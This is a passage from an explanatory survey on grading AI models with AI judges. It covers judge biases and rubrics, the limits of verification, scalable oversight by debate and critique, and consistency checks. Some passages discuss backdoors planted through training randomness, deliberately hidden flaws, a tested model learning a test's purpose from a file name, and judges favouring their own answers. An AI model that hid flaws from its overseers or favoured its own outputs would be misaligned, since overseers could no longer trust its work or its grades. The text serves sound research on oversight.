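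The ranking of judges also changed between benchmarks. Norman and colleagues report moves of up to 14 places, although their table shows Llama 3.3 70B falling 15, from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Some rank changes mean little because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench are so close together. Llama's drop matters, though, because it agreed with only 66% of JudgeBench's labels, and guessing would get about half right. The kappas of three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but stayed at about 0.45 on MT-Bench. Validating these judges only against preferences would have missed a large improvement in their ability to recognize correct answers.

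Norman and colleagues also repeated comparisons several times and measured how consistent each judge was with itself, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They showed each pair of answers in both orders to measure position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. An unbiased judge should pick each position half the time, so they report how far each judge's rate was from 0.5.

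| Judge | Self-consistency on MT-Bench | Position bias on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.875 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge in the study and also the most biased by position, choosing the same position about 69% of the time. A judge can be both, because one that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent, but its verdicts would contain no information about the answers. The researchers also removed deliberate randomness from the judges' output, which partly explains the high consistency.

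Norman and colleagues used one prompt and only English text, and they turned off or limited reasoning in models that normally reason at length. The figures might be better with reasoning on. But under any settings, repeating the same test can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time, so a high consistency score doesn't show that the judge is accurate.

### Position and length

Zheng and colleagues found strong position bias in AI judges. They generated two similar answers to each question and showed them to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and an early Claude model did so in 24%. The test is hard, since people might not be able to tell such similar answers apart either. In one example about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 preferred whichever answer came first and praised it as more detailed. Its explanation sounded sensible both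 times, which suggests that a judge's explanation is weak evidence of what determined its verdict, even when it sounds sensible.

By 2026 position bias had become much smaller in the better judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position hardly affected the language models it tested from that year, though emotional tone and signs of authority still affected them as much as they affected older models. Norman and colleagues' results are less encouraging, with a position bias of 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.094 for DeepSeek V3.2, so it's still worth checking a particular judge for it.

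Length bias is a tendency to favour longer answers even when the extra text doesn't make them better. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by adding a reworded copy of the list to 23 answers that contained one. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges. The correlation between verdicts and length difference was below 0.011 for every judge.

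Part of the apparent change in how judges treat length is real. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that judges from 2026 penalize padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded. But the studies measured different things. Zheng and colleagues added text without adding information, while Norman and colleagues looked at ordinary answers. If the longer answers in a test are usually better, a judge that penalizes length could still show zero correlation between length and score.

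*Judging the Judges* also artificially lengthened answers and found that the direction of the bias depends on the model. Three of its five judges preferred the expanded answers, Claude preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was roughly neutral. All five correctly preferred the longer answer when the shorter one had been cut off. These results don't establish that length bias has gone away, but evaluators can no longer assume that a judge favours long answers.

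### Favouritism or better answers

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality justifies. A very good model should often choose its own answers, because they are often better. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters gave it, and Claude gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and the researchers couldn't tell whether self-preference caused the differences.

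Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing the judge's choices with those of neutral judges, which are models from other families that wrote neither answer. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) calls a judge's choice of its own answer legitimate self-preference if the neutral judges also prefer that answer, and illegitimate if they prefer the rival's. Suppose the results for 100 questions are as follows.

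| | Neutral judges prefer its own answer | Neutral judges prefer the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks its own answer | 55 | 15 |
| Judge picks the rival's | 5 | 25 |

The judge chose its own answer 70 times, and the neutral judges agreed with 55 of those choices. In the other 15, they preferred the rival's answer. The judge made the opposite mistake, choosing the rival's answer when the neutral judges preferred its own, only five times. This imbalance suggests favouritism. If the judge had made ten mistakes each way, it would have been just as inaccurate, but there would be no sign that it favoured itself.

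The method depends on the neutral judges being right, or at least not sharing the judge's preferences. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) describes a version that uses the majority vote of three models. If all three also favor long introductions, the method will treat the judge's preference for its own long introductions as legitimate. *Breaking the Mirror* guards against this by having people check 283 of the neutral judges' verdicts.

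*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) uses pairs of answers whose scores are almost equal. On such pairs, a fair judge should pick its own answer about half the time. This avoids having to decide which answer is better, but someone still has to establish that the two are equally good.

A third approach changes who the judge thinks wrote the answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, so writing style couldn't reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. When the researchers added labels, judges scored selections labelled as their own higher and those labelled as another's lower, whether or not the labels were true. Evaluators should hide the models' names, but that may not be enough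 for ordinary text, because a judge might still favour a style like its own.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad question, such as which reply is better, with many narrow ones. In HealthBench, an AI judge applies the physicians' criteria. Here is an invented rubric for the earlier question of whether chest pain could be indigestion.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says which symptoms need emergency care | +8 | Yes |
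| Asks how long the pain has lasted | +4 | No |
| Describes common signs of indigestion | +3 | Yes |
| States that the pain is certainly indigestion | −10 | No |

The judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and a program adds the points. This reply earns 11 of a possible 15, or 73%. Some evaluators send each criterion to the judge separately, so that a good impression on one doesn't affect the next. Others send the whole rubric at once, which is cheaper.

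The person who writes the rubric now makes most of the difficult judgements. If the physician thinks that asking about duration deserves 8 points instead of 4, the same reply scores 11 out of 19, or 58%. A reply earns no points for noticing something the physician didn't think of, such as a medicine the patient mentioned. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to state what their criteria miss and whose values they embed. They also point out that agreement with a reference score is only one part of validity, which should include the consequences of using the scores.

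Narrow questions make verdicts more repeatable. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 applied 510 rubric items five times each and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them. Agreement with people is lower and varies between studies. In *LexRubric* (2026), an AI judge agreed with experts on 79.36% of items on legal questions, with a kappa of 0.589. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.76, but the human graders were two of the paper's authors, who presumably understood the rubric better than most people would.

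AI judges do less well when a criterion has several levels. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and Tang (2026) found that one model's marks for short science answers agreed well with experts' when it chose between two grades, but agreed less as the rubric added more grades.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges on samples from seven benchmarks. On HealthBench, three inexpensive language models matched the majority of human graders on 70.4% to 79.6% of the criteria. On all seven sets of criteria with ordered levels, the judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with the human labels. The judges may share mistakes, but the human graders may also have followed conventions that the judges weren't given, because the humans had each benchmark's original instructions and the judges had the researchers' own versions.

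In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the wording of rubrics made AI judges agree more with one another but not more with people. A team that revises its rubric until three AI judges agree may therefore be no closer to measuring what its experts meant.

### Marking student essays

University essays are a useful test of AI judges because examiners have already marked them and the marks have consequences. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, the report of a Cambridge-led project, compares the official marks with those given by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. According to the University of Cambridge, 125 psychology students contributed 761 essays, written between 2022 and 2025.

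Across three models, the AI and official marks fell in the same degree band between 35% and 65% of the time, depending on the model and university. British universities have five such bands, from a First to a Fail.

| | Essays | Same degree band | Average difference in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 |

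The models were much more consistent than accurate. When OPRAISE had them mark 100 essays again over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. They also agreed with one another more closely than with the official marks, although all three chose the same band for only 56% of essays.

The AI models' marks were closer to the middle than the official marks. On average, every model gave an essay with an official mark of 75 several points less, and one with a mark of 50 several points more. Neither changing the prompt nor combining the models removed the effect. The models also gave slightly higher marks to essays with greater length, more complex sentences or a wider vocabulary, though these features had almost no relation to the official marks.

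Some of the pull towards the middle would appear even with a second human marker. Suppose the average mark is 60 and two examiners' marks have a correlation of 0.6. An essay that one examiner marks at 75 will then get about 69 from the other on average, because some of the 75 was probably generosity or luck. But the second examiner's marks would be as spread out overall as the first's, while the AI marks were less spread out than the human ones. OPRAISE compares the spreads using a score that equals 1 when they are the same, and the models scored between 0.47 and 0.82.

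Even this could partly reflect noise in the official marks. If examiners' marks correlate at 0.6 with each other, a marker who made no random errors would have a spread of √0.6, or about 0.77, relative to the examiners. A relative spread of 0.47 is hard to explain this way, because the examiners' marks would have to correlate at only about 0.22. At least some of the models therefore probably do avoid high and low marks. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* found a similar pattern in 50 bioscience essays, where ChatGPT gave higher marks on average than people did and varied them less.

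A judge that shrinks every difference by the same proportion still puts essays in the right order. But a university that uses its marks to award Firsts at 70 will deny one to some students who deserve it. The judge in the EuroExec study of business questions instead exaggerated the differences between good and bad models, so we can't apply one standard correction to every judge.

### When a judge can replace people

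The practical case for AI judges is strong. The legal experts in *LexRubric* cost about $221 to grade 50 items three times each. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, three language models each judged about 5,000 criteria, which cost roughly $2 to $20 per model and took 14 to 105 minutes. A team can therefore grade every version of its model instead of one or two a year. It can also use the same judge for old and new models, which is difficult with a panel of experts. This works only if the judge stays the same, and Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update their models without notice.

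A cheap judge doesn't need to be perfect, but it is hard to know how good it needs to be. Whether 63% agreement on degree bands is acceptable depends largely on how often a second examiner would have agreed with the first. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to make this comparison directly. It checks whether a judge matches a group of people about as well as a member of that group does, and requires at least three people and between 50 and 100 items that they have all rated.

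The test leaves out one person at a time. For each item, it checks whether the judge or the person left out is closer to the others. Let ρ_J be the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and ρ_P the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats that person if there is statistically significant evidence that

ρ_J > ρ_P − ε,

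where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper and faster. The judge passes the whole test if it beats at least half the people.

Suppose three doctors rate 100 replies, and we leave out the first doctor to compare with the judge. The judge's ratings are closer to those of the other two doctors on 14 replies, the first doctor's are closer on 16, and the two are equally close on 70. Counting ties for both, ρ_J is 0.84 and ρ_P is 0.86. If ε is 0.15, ρ_J must exceed 0.71. It does so by 13 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance with 100 replies. We repeat the calculation leaving out each of the other two doctors in turn.

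This standard is better than an arbitrary cutoff for agreement because it accounts for how hard the task is for people. It also doesn't treat a majority vote as the truth. On nine of the ten datasets in Calderon and colleagues' experiments, at least one of the six models passed with at least one prompt. That is encouraging, but with so many combinations of model and prompt, some may have passed by luck, so a team that chooses its judge by trying many combinations should retest it on new items.

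Someone still has to choose ε, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a cheaper grader. The human graders also have to be reliable. If all three doctors believe the same outdated advice, a judge that repeats it will pass, while a more accurate judge may fail.

A pass also applies only to the kind of material in the test. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, used a version of the test that compares the judge with a single expert's marks. GPT-5.4-mini passed on human-written answers but failed on answers from AI models. Its marks for whether the result was correct also correlated less closely with the human marks on AI answers (0.62) than on human-written ones (0.76). The sample was small, so the difference may not appear in a larger one. Even so, a team grading AI answers should validate its judge on AI answers, preferably from models as good as the ones it plans to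 test.

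## Can a grader judge work it could not have done?

A team may also want to grade a model that is better at the task than any judge it has, human or AI. How much the scores mean then depends on whether checking the work is easier than producing it, as it often is. A Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds that a team may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while other people can quickly see whether it works. Checking whether the site keeps their passwords safe takes longer.

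People who expect checking work to be generally easier than doing it give three reasons, each of which holds only for some kinds of work: many problems have short checks, a grader can confirm a flaw once someone else has found it, and we constantly judge work we couldn't do ourselves.

### Problems with short checks

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes most people a while, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, and P is the class that a computer can answer quickly without such evidence. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but not to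 solve.

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) cites the belief that P ≠ NP as evidence that evaluation is generally easier than generation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. If P ≠ NP, some of those problems are hard to solve, but it doesn't follow that most of the work we care about can be checked quickly.

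Some tasks are easier to do than to check. It's easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello", but no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will stop. Leike gives the example of encrypting a picture of a dog, which is easy, but it's very hard for someone without the key to tell whether a file is an encrypted picture of a dog.

The producer can often supply what the grader lacks, such as the key to the file or a program simple enough that it obviously stops. A grader can then reject any work that comes without evidence the grader can check, though this means losing some good work. Leike imagines an AI system with a reliable "intuition" that a certain number is prime. The system writes efficient code that relies on the number being prime, but can't give any evidence that it is. Reviewers would have to throw the code away and use something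 slower, even though the code works.

In 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Someone who could never have found one of the Lean proofs can still accept it after checking that the formal statement matches the intended one. The other manuscripts need a specialist to read them, which is probably much easier than finding the results but still takes a lot of work. If 200 manuscripts had no formal proof and each took a week to check, one specialist would need about four years.

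### Flaws that someone else finds

A grader who couldn't find a mistake may still recognize it when someone else points it out, so Marro and colleagues ask people to judge a single disputed step rather than a whole proof. In software, someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. An evaluator can therefore have one AI model look for flaws in another's work, and the grader needs to judge only the flaws the first model reports.

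Leike reports that labellers who had a model's critiques found 50% more flaws than labellers working alone. The size of the effect surprised him, since the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people. He suggests that the labellers may not have been very careful, or that even a fairly weak model is good at noticing random flaws.

Finding more flaws doesn't tell us how many are left. If a summary contains ten flaws and a person working alone finds four, a 50% improvement brings the total to six, and four remain. That may be enough to choose the better of two summaries, but not to certify that a program has no security holes, because some may remain after every hole that critics report is fixed.

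Some false claims are also hard to refute. Suppose a model claims that a very large number is prime when it isn't. An honest critic might know from a statistical test that the claim is wrong but be unable to name a divisor, because finding one could take far too long. AI researchers call this kind of difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem. Leike replies that people can learn how the statistical test works and accept its result as evidence. That solves the problem for prime numbers, but he acknowledges that other tasks may have no such test.

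Deliberately hidden flaws are harder to catch. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training a model can plant a backdoor in it, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will approve the training code. Reviewers who suspect that code contains an attack can't simply run it to see what happens. Leike concedes that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding what's wrong with it.

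### Judging what we could not make

Leike gives everyday examples of people judging work they didn't do. Football fans can tell who is winning, people who can't build a smartphone can tell which of two is nicer to use, and companies decide whom to promote without redoing everybody's work. The football example shows little about grading without an objective target, because the rules of the game supply one. Phones are a better comparison, but shoppers can't always judge quality. Leike himself mentions nutritional supplements, where buyers would need a laboratory to detect contamination and the market is full of poor products.

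His closest comparison is academic review. By his estimate, a paper for the AI conference NeurIPS takes more than 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike calls this an incredibly high rate of agreement, but most of it could arise by chance. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees that drew lots would agree

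0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%

of the time. On that assumption, 77% corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.39. Reviewers are clearly doing better than drawing lots, but the committees could also agree to accept a paper with a mistake that neither noticed. Leike is careful to say only that evaluation is easier for the task of getting a paper into NeurIPS, which may or may not advance science.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, draws the opposite lesson from shopping. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would find flaws he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Buyers who don't notice a flaw don't avoid the product, so the company has no reason to fix it. He believes this is true of most goods, but presents it as an expectation, not a survey result. One reader replied that his own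 research into popular products had mostly turned up good features he hadn't known about.

Wentworth would presumably find it much harder to build a better refrigerator than to find out what is wrong with his own, so his examples are compatible with checking being easier than producing. They count against the stronger claim that checking is easy enough for ordinary buyers to notice what matters. The weaker claim is often enough for deciding whether to delegate, since an imperfect refrigerator is better than one we'd have to make ourselves. But to trust a grade, we need the stronger claim to hold, at least for the flaws the grade is supposed to reflect.

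A comment under Wentworth's post describes a problem with choosing a refrigerator that more effort wouldn't solve. The best refrigerator for someone depends on their long-term values, which they can't write down precisely. Even if an AI system gave them a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best for them, they couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about what they value.

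### Research that is hard to evaluate

The disagreement between Leike and Wentworth is really about whether AI systems can take over alignment research. Leike, writing about OpenAI's approach, wanted to build a system that does the research while people concentrate on evaluating it. He thinks his everyday examples strongly suggest that this is feasible, but doesn't claim they prove it. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike accepted that the principle has exceptions and said the question was whether it fails for the things we are interested in. He claimed that it holds for academic research, including alignment research.

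He also argues that human researchers need the principle just as much. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anybody else, and each developer would have to solve it again.

Wentworth thinks the ignorance of whoever delegates the work is a major bottleneck. People don't know exactly what they want from alignment research or which details to look at, so he expects AI systems to produce research with the same kind of unnoticed flaws as his household goods. He guesses that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks verification is generally easy, and he is very confident that this view is wrong. Even so, he thinks there is a significant chance that AI will do most alignment work successfully.

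In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) responds to Leike's point about human researchers. When we evaluate a colleague's work, we usually know something about the colleague, for instance that she is trying to get it right. Carlsmith distinguishes this evaluation of the process behind the work from evaluation of the output itself. Suppose a detective believes Bob's alibi because the story is detailed and consistent, and Bob doesn't seem capable of inventing it. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. A reviewer with a good record on human papers might therefore do worse on AI papers that look just like them.

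Carlsmith also thinks the difficulty of evaluation varies with the type of research. Work that aims to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text, is the easiest to evaluate. In what he calls normal science, which is harder, people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it means. They have done this fairly well in fields like physics and biology, because new experiments and mathematical checks expose many of their mistakes. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, is the hardest. People have little to rely on except thinking about the question, and experts have a weaker record of reaching agreement.

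Much alignment research is experimental, so Carlsmith would automate that part first and use it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. This seems sensible, but it depends heavily on people's ability to interpret experiments. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out that research that looks clear-cut can contain many small judgement calls. An AI agent testing another model has to decide which behaviour to look for and how to interpret what it finds. It may also make mistakes that reviewers aren't used to looking for. Their example is an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

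In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents unpublished research questions from NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one paper, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

The study covered only two papers, and their authors may be attached to their own way of answering a question. Still, they had done the research themselves, so they were unusually well placed to judge the agents' results. The study doesn't show what reviewers in the same field who had never worked on the question would have decided. Researchers could find out by giving such reviewers the agents' results and comparing their verdicts with the authors'. If many of them accepted the work, this would be direct evidence that people can miss bad research in their own field when they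 haven't done the same work.

### Answer keys and the judge's own ability

Grading is much easier with an answer key, because the grader only needs to compare each answer with the key. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI judges depend on having one.

Krumdick and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions, 40 from the mathematics and reasoning categories of MT-Bench and 160 new ones about business and finance. Three analysts labelled each answer correct, incorrect or "not sure", and marked it incorrect if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear verdict. Five of the six models also served as judges, so the researchers could compare how well each judge graded answers to questions it had answered correctly and to questions it had got wrong.

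The table gives the agreement between GPT-4o and the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when GPT-4o graded one answer at a time.

| Reference answer given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| A human-written answer | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's overall kappa was 0.48, which masks the much lower 0.21. GPT-4o had answered about 70% of the questions correctly, so the overall figure mostly reflects its grading on questions it could answer. When it had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to a question it had got wrong, kappa was 0.28 without a reference, 0.14 with its own wrong answer as the reference, and 0.80 with a human-written reference.

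The quality of the reference answers can matter more than the strength of the grader. When grading single answers, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human-written references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 using its own answers as references. GPT-4o did better at choosing between two answers, scoring 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

The analysts also had the human-written references, which probably raised their agreement with judges that used the same ones. If a reference was wrong, both might have made the same mistake. Krumdick and colleagues had each new reference verified at least twice, so shared errors are unlikely to explain the increase from 0.21 to 0.67. The increase shows how much an answer key can help when it is almost always right, but many answer keys are less reliable. When Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for their part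 of MT-Bench, they found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

A team could have a model draft the reference answers and pay experts to check them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its verified answers worked about as well as human-written references, with no statistically significant difference. This approach again assumes that the experts can recognize a correct answer.

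All of these models are old. Newer judges can answer many more of the questions, so they would probably grade this set better. Norman and colleagues found this kind of improvement across successive OpenAI models on JudgeBench. But evaluators also give newer judges harder questions. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) found that judges in three languages tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference answer. In the most extreme case, adding a reference reversed 85% of the verdicts. In the sample that people had also graded, the new verdicts generally agreed better with the human ones. They recommend trying a judge on a sample with references before using it without them.

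Judges don't always follow the reference answer, either. In another recent experiment, researchers replaced correct reference answers with incorrect ones and asked judges to grade against them. The judges became much less reliable because they relied on what they had learned in training when it conflicted with the reference. Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. Krumdick and colleagues also saw judges overrule a wrong reference, sometimes correctly.

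Overruling a false reference answer may be good judgement. Overruling a correct one is a problem, because the judge most needs the reference on questions it would get wrong. The swapped references were deliberately false, so the experiment shows that judges will go against a reference, but not how often they reject a correct one.

### Scalable oversight

Work that nobody has done before has no answer key, so researchers look for ways to strengthen the grader. They call these methods scalable oversight, which *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as training AI systems to help people supervise. In critique, a model points out flaws. In debate, two models argue for different answers and the grader picks a winner. Evaluators can also break a large question into smaller ones that the grader can check.

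These methods are hard to test on the tasks that matter most, because nobody knows whether the grader's verdict is right. Researchers therefore test them on questions that experts can already answer. They give non-experts the questions without the experts' answers, then measure whether a model's help brings the non-experts closer to those answers.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as the non-expert judges. On every type of task, the judges did better with a debate than when a single model argued for an answer that might be right or wrong. Debate also made judges more accurate than they were with no help when the debaters could see a text that the judges couldn't, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where everyone had the same information.

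Earlier in 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues) had found large gains from debate on questions about stories. The debaters had read the story and could quote from it, but the judges hadn't read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where both debaters and judges were people, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single expert.

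*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) tested simple conversation with an unreliable chatbot. People who discussed questions with it did better than the chatbot alone and better than people without it, both on exam questions and when reading under time pressure.

In the story experiments, judges lacked the text but had the skill to understand it, so a quotation was an ideal short check. Anyone can see whether a quotation supports an answer. But no single quotation would show that a research plan is sound. The mixed results on mathematics and logic suggest that debate helps much less when judges lack a skill than when they lack only a document.

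All of these tests also need questions with known answers. They can show that a method works on questions experts can settle, but we have to assume that it also works on questions they can't. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split the task into small pieces and listened to AI debates about it. String theorists might have the same trouble evaluating superhuman work. He is more hopeful about evaluating research at the level of the best human experts, which he wants to automate first.

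Splitting up a question creates a further difficulty, because the grader has to combine the answers. Suppose five experiments each indicate that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are misleading is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But if all five rely on the same assumption, and there is a 2% chance that a mistake in it makes them all misleading, that chance is at least 1 in 50. A grader could check each experiment perfectly, including its stated uncertainty, and still underestimate the combined risk by a factor of 2,000. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods such as debate can solve this, because evidence from AI researchers is likely to share many assumptions.

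Another approach is to study how a model's performance carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. In an example from Carlsmith, evaluators who can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3, which they can't grade. Leike would avoid relying on this kind of generalization wherever possible. Once people stop evaluating what a system does, he says, they are "flying blind", because they can't tell whether the pattern still holds.

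### Answers that contradict each other

A grader who can't tell whether either of two answers is right may still notice that they can't both be right. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without getting past the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning but only a 40% chance of getting past the group stage has made a mistake. A grader can see this without knowing how good Argentina's team is.

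Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn this idea into a general method. Let f be the model and x₁, x₂ and so on its inputs. The evaluator chooses a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers, such that whenever P holds for the inputs, Q must hold for the true answers. The model is consistent if

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

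for all inputs. In the football example, P is that winning the tournament requires getting past the group stage, and Q is that the first probability can't exceed the second. People need to be able to check both relations, but they don't need to know the true answers.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. People can't reliably correct these ratings, but they know that some positions are equivalent. If neither side has any pawns or can castle, rotating the board changes nothing, so the rating should stay the same. Playing the only legal move shouldn't change the rating either.

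The chess program Leela was consistent most of the time. On 200,000 positions without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board changed its rating of the position by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68%, but the estimate fell to zero after Black played the move Leela recommended. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, so these percentages may be a poor guide to how often Leela would fail against a determined opponent.

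The language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were much less consistent as forecasters. The world record for the men's 100 metres can only stay the same or get faster, so a forecast for a later year should never be slower than one for an earlier year. Both models broke this kind of rule when forecasting sporting records. Newer models may well do better, but evaluators could run the same test on any forecaster without waiting for the events to happen.

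A failed check proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one. Passing proves much less, because a useless model can pass too. A chess program that rated every position 0 would pass all of these checks, and so would a forecaster that gave every event in the football test a 50% chance. Fluri and colleagues point out that even proving a model is consistent on all inputs is usually very hard, while one counterexample proves it isn't.

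Consistency checks can put a lower limit on a model's errors but not an upper limit. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 separate pairs of answers and finds that the two answers contradict each other in ten of them. At least ten of the 200 answers must be wrong, so the error rate is at least 5%. Any number of the other 190 answers, from none to all, could also be wrong.

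## What can be inferred when the true scores are unknown

A consistency check can show that a model makes mistakes, but people who compare models usually want to know which one makes fewer. If an AI judge has graded the answers and nobody knows the true grades, the ranking may be wrong if the judge's mistakes help some models more than others.

### How a fairly accurate judge can rank the worse model first

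Suppose that every answer is either good or bad, and that the judge passes or fails it. Where people's values differ, "good" has to mean that the answer meets a standard somebody has set. Two rates then describe the judge: p is the share of good answers it passes, and q is the share of bad answers it fails. If b is a model's true score, the share of its answers that are good, the judge gives the model a score of

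S = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q).

The first term covers good answers that pass, and the second covers bad answers that pass by mistake. In the following example, the same judge grades two imaginary models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True score, b | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Share of good answers the judge passes, p | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Share of bad answers the judge fails, q | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Score from the judge, S | 0.75 | 0.736 |
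| Correct verdicts | 81% | 78% |

Model A scores 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.75, and Model B scores 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.736. The judge ranks A first even though B's true score is ten points higher and roughly four in five of the judge's verdicts are correct.

The judge bias is the judge's score minus the true score, here +5 points for A and −6.4 points for B. If the bias had been equal for both models, the judge would still have ranked them correctly. But this judge fails more of B's good answers than A's, perhaps because B solves some problems in ways the judge can't follow.

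Grading more answers makes the wrong ranking more likely. If the judge grades 1,000 separate answers from each model, A will wrongly come first about three quarters of the time. With 10,000 answers each, this rises to about 99%, because the margins of error shrink around the wrong scores.

A judge that agrees with the truth on most answers can still be heavily biased. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that if a judge is right on a share r of a model's answers, its bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction, because all of its mistakes may favor the model or all may count against it. With 81% agreement, a model with a true score of 0.70 could be scored anywhere from 0.51 to 0.89. The judge may overrate one model and underrate another, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only if the true scores differ by more than 2(1 −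 r), or 38 points in this case. To guarantee the right order for two models that are two points apart, the judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time on both.

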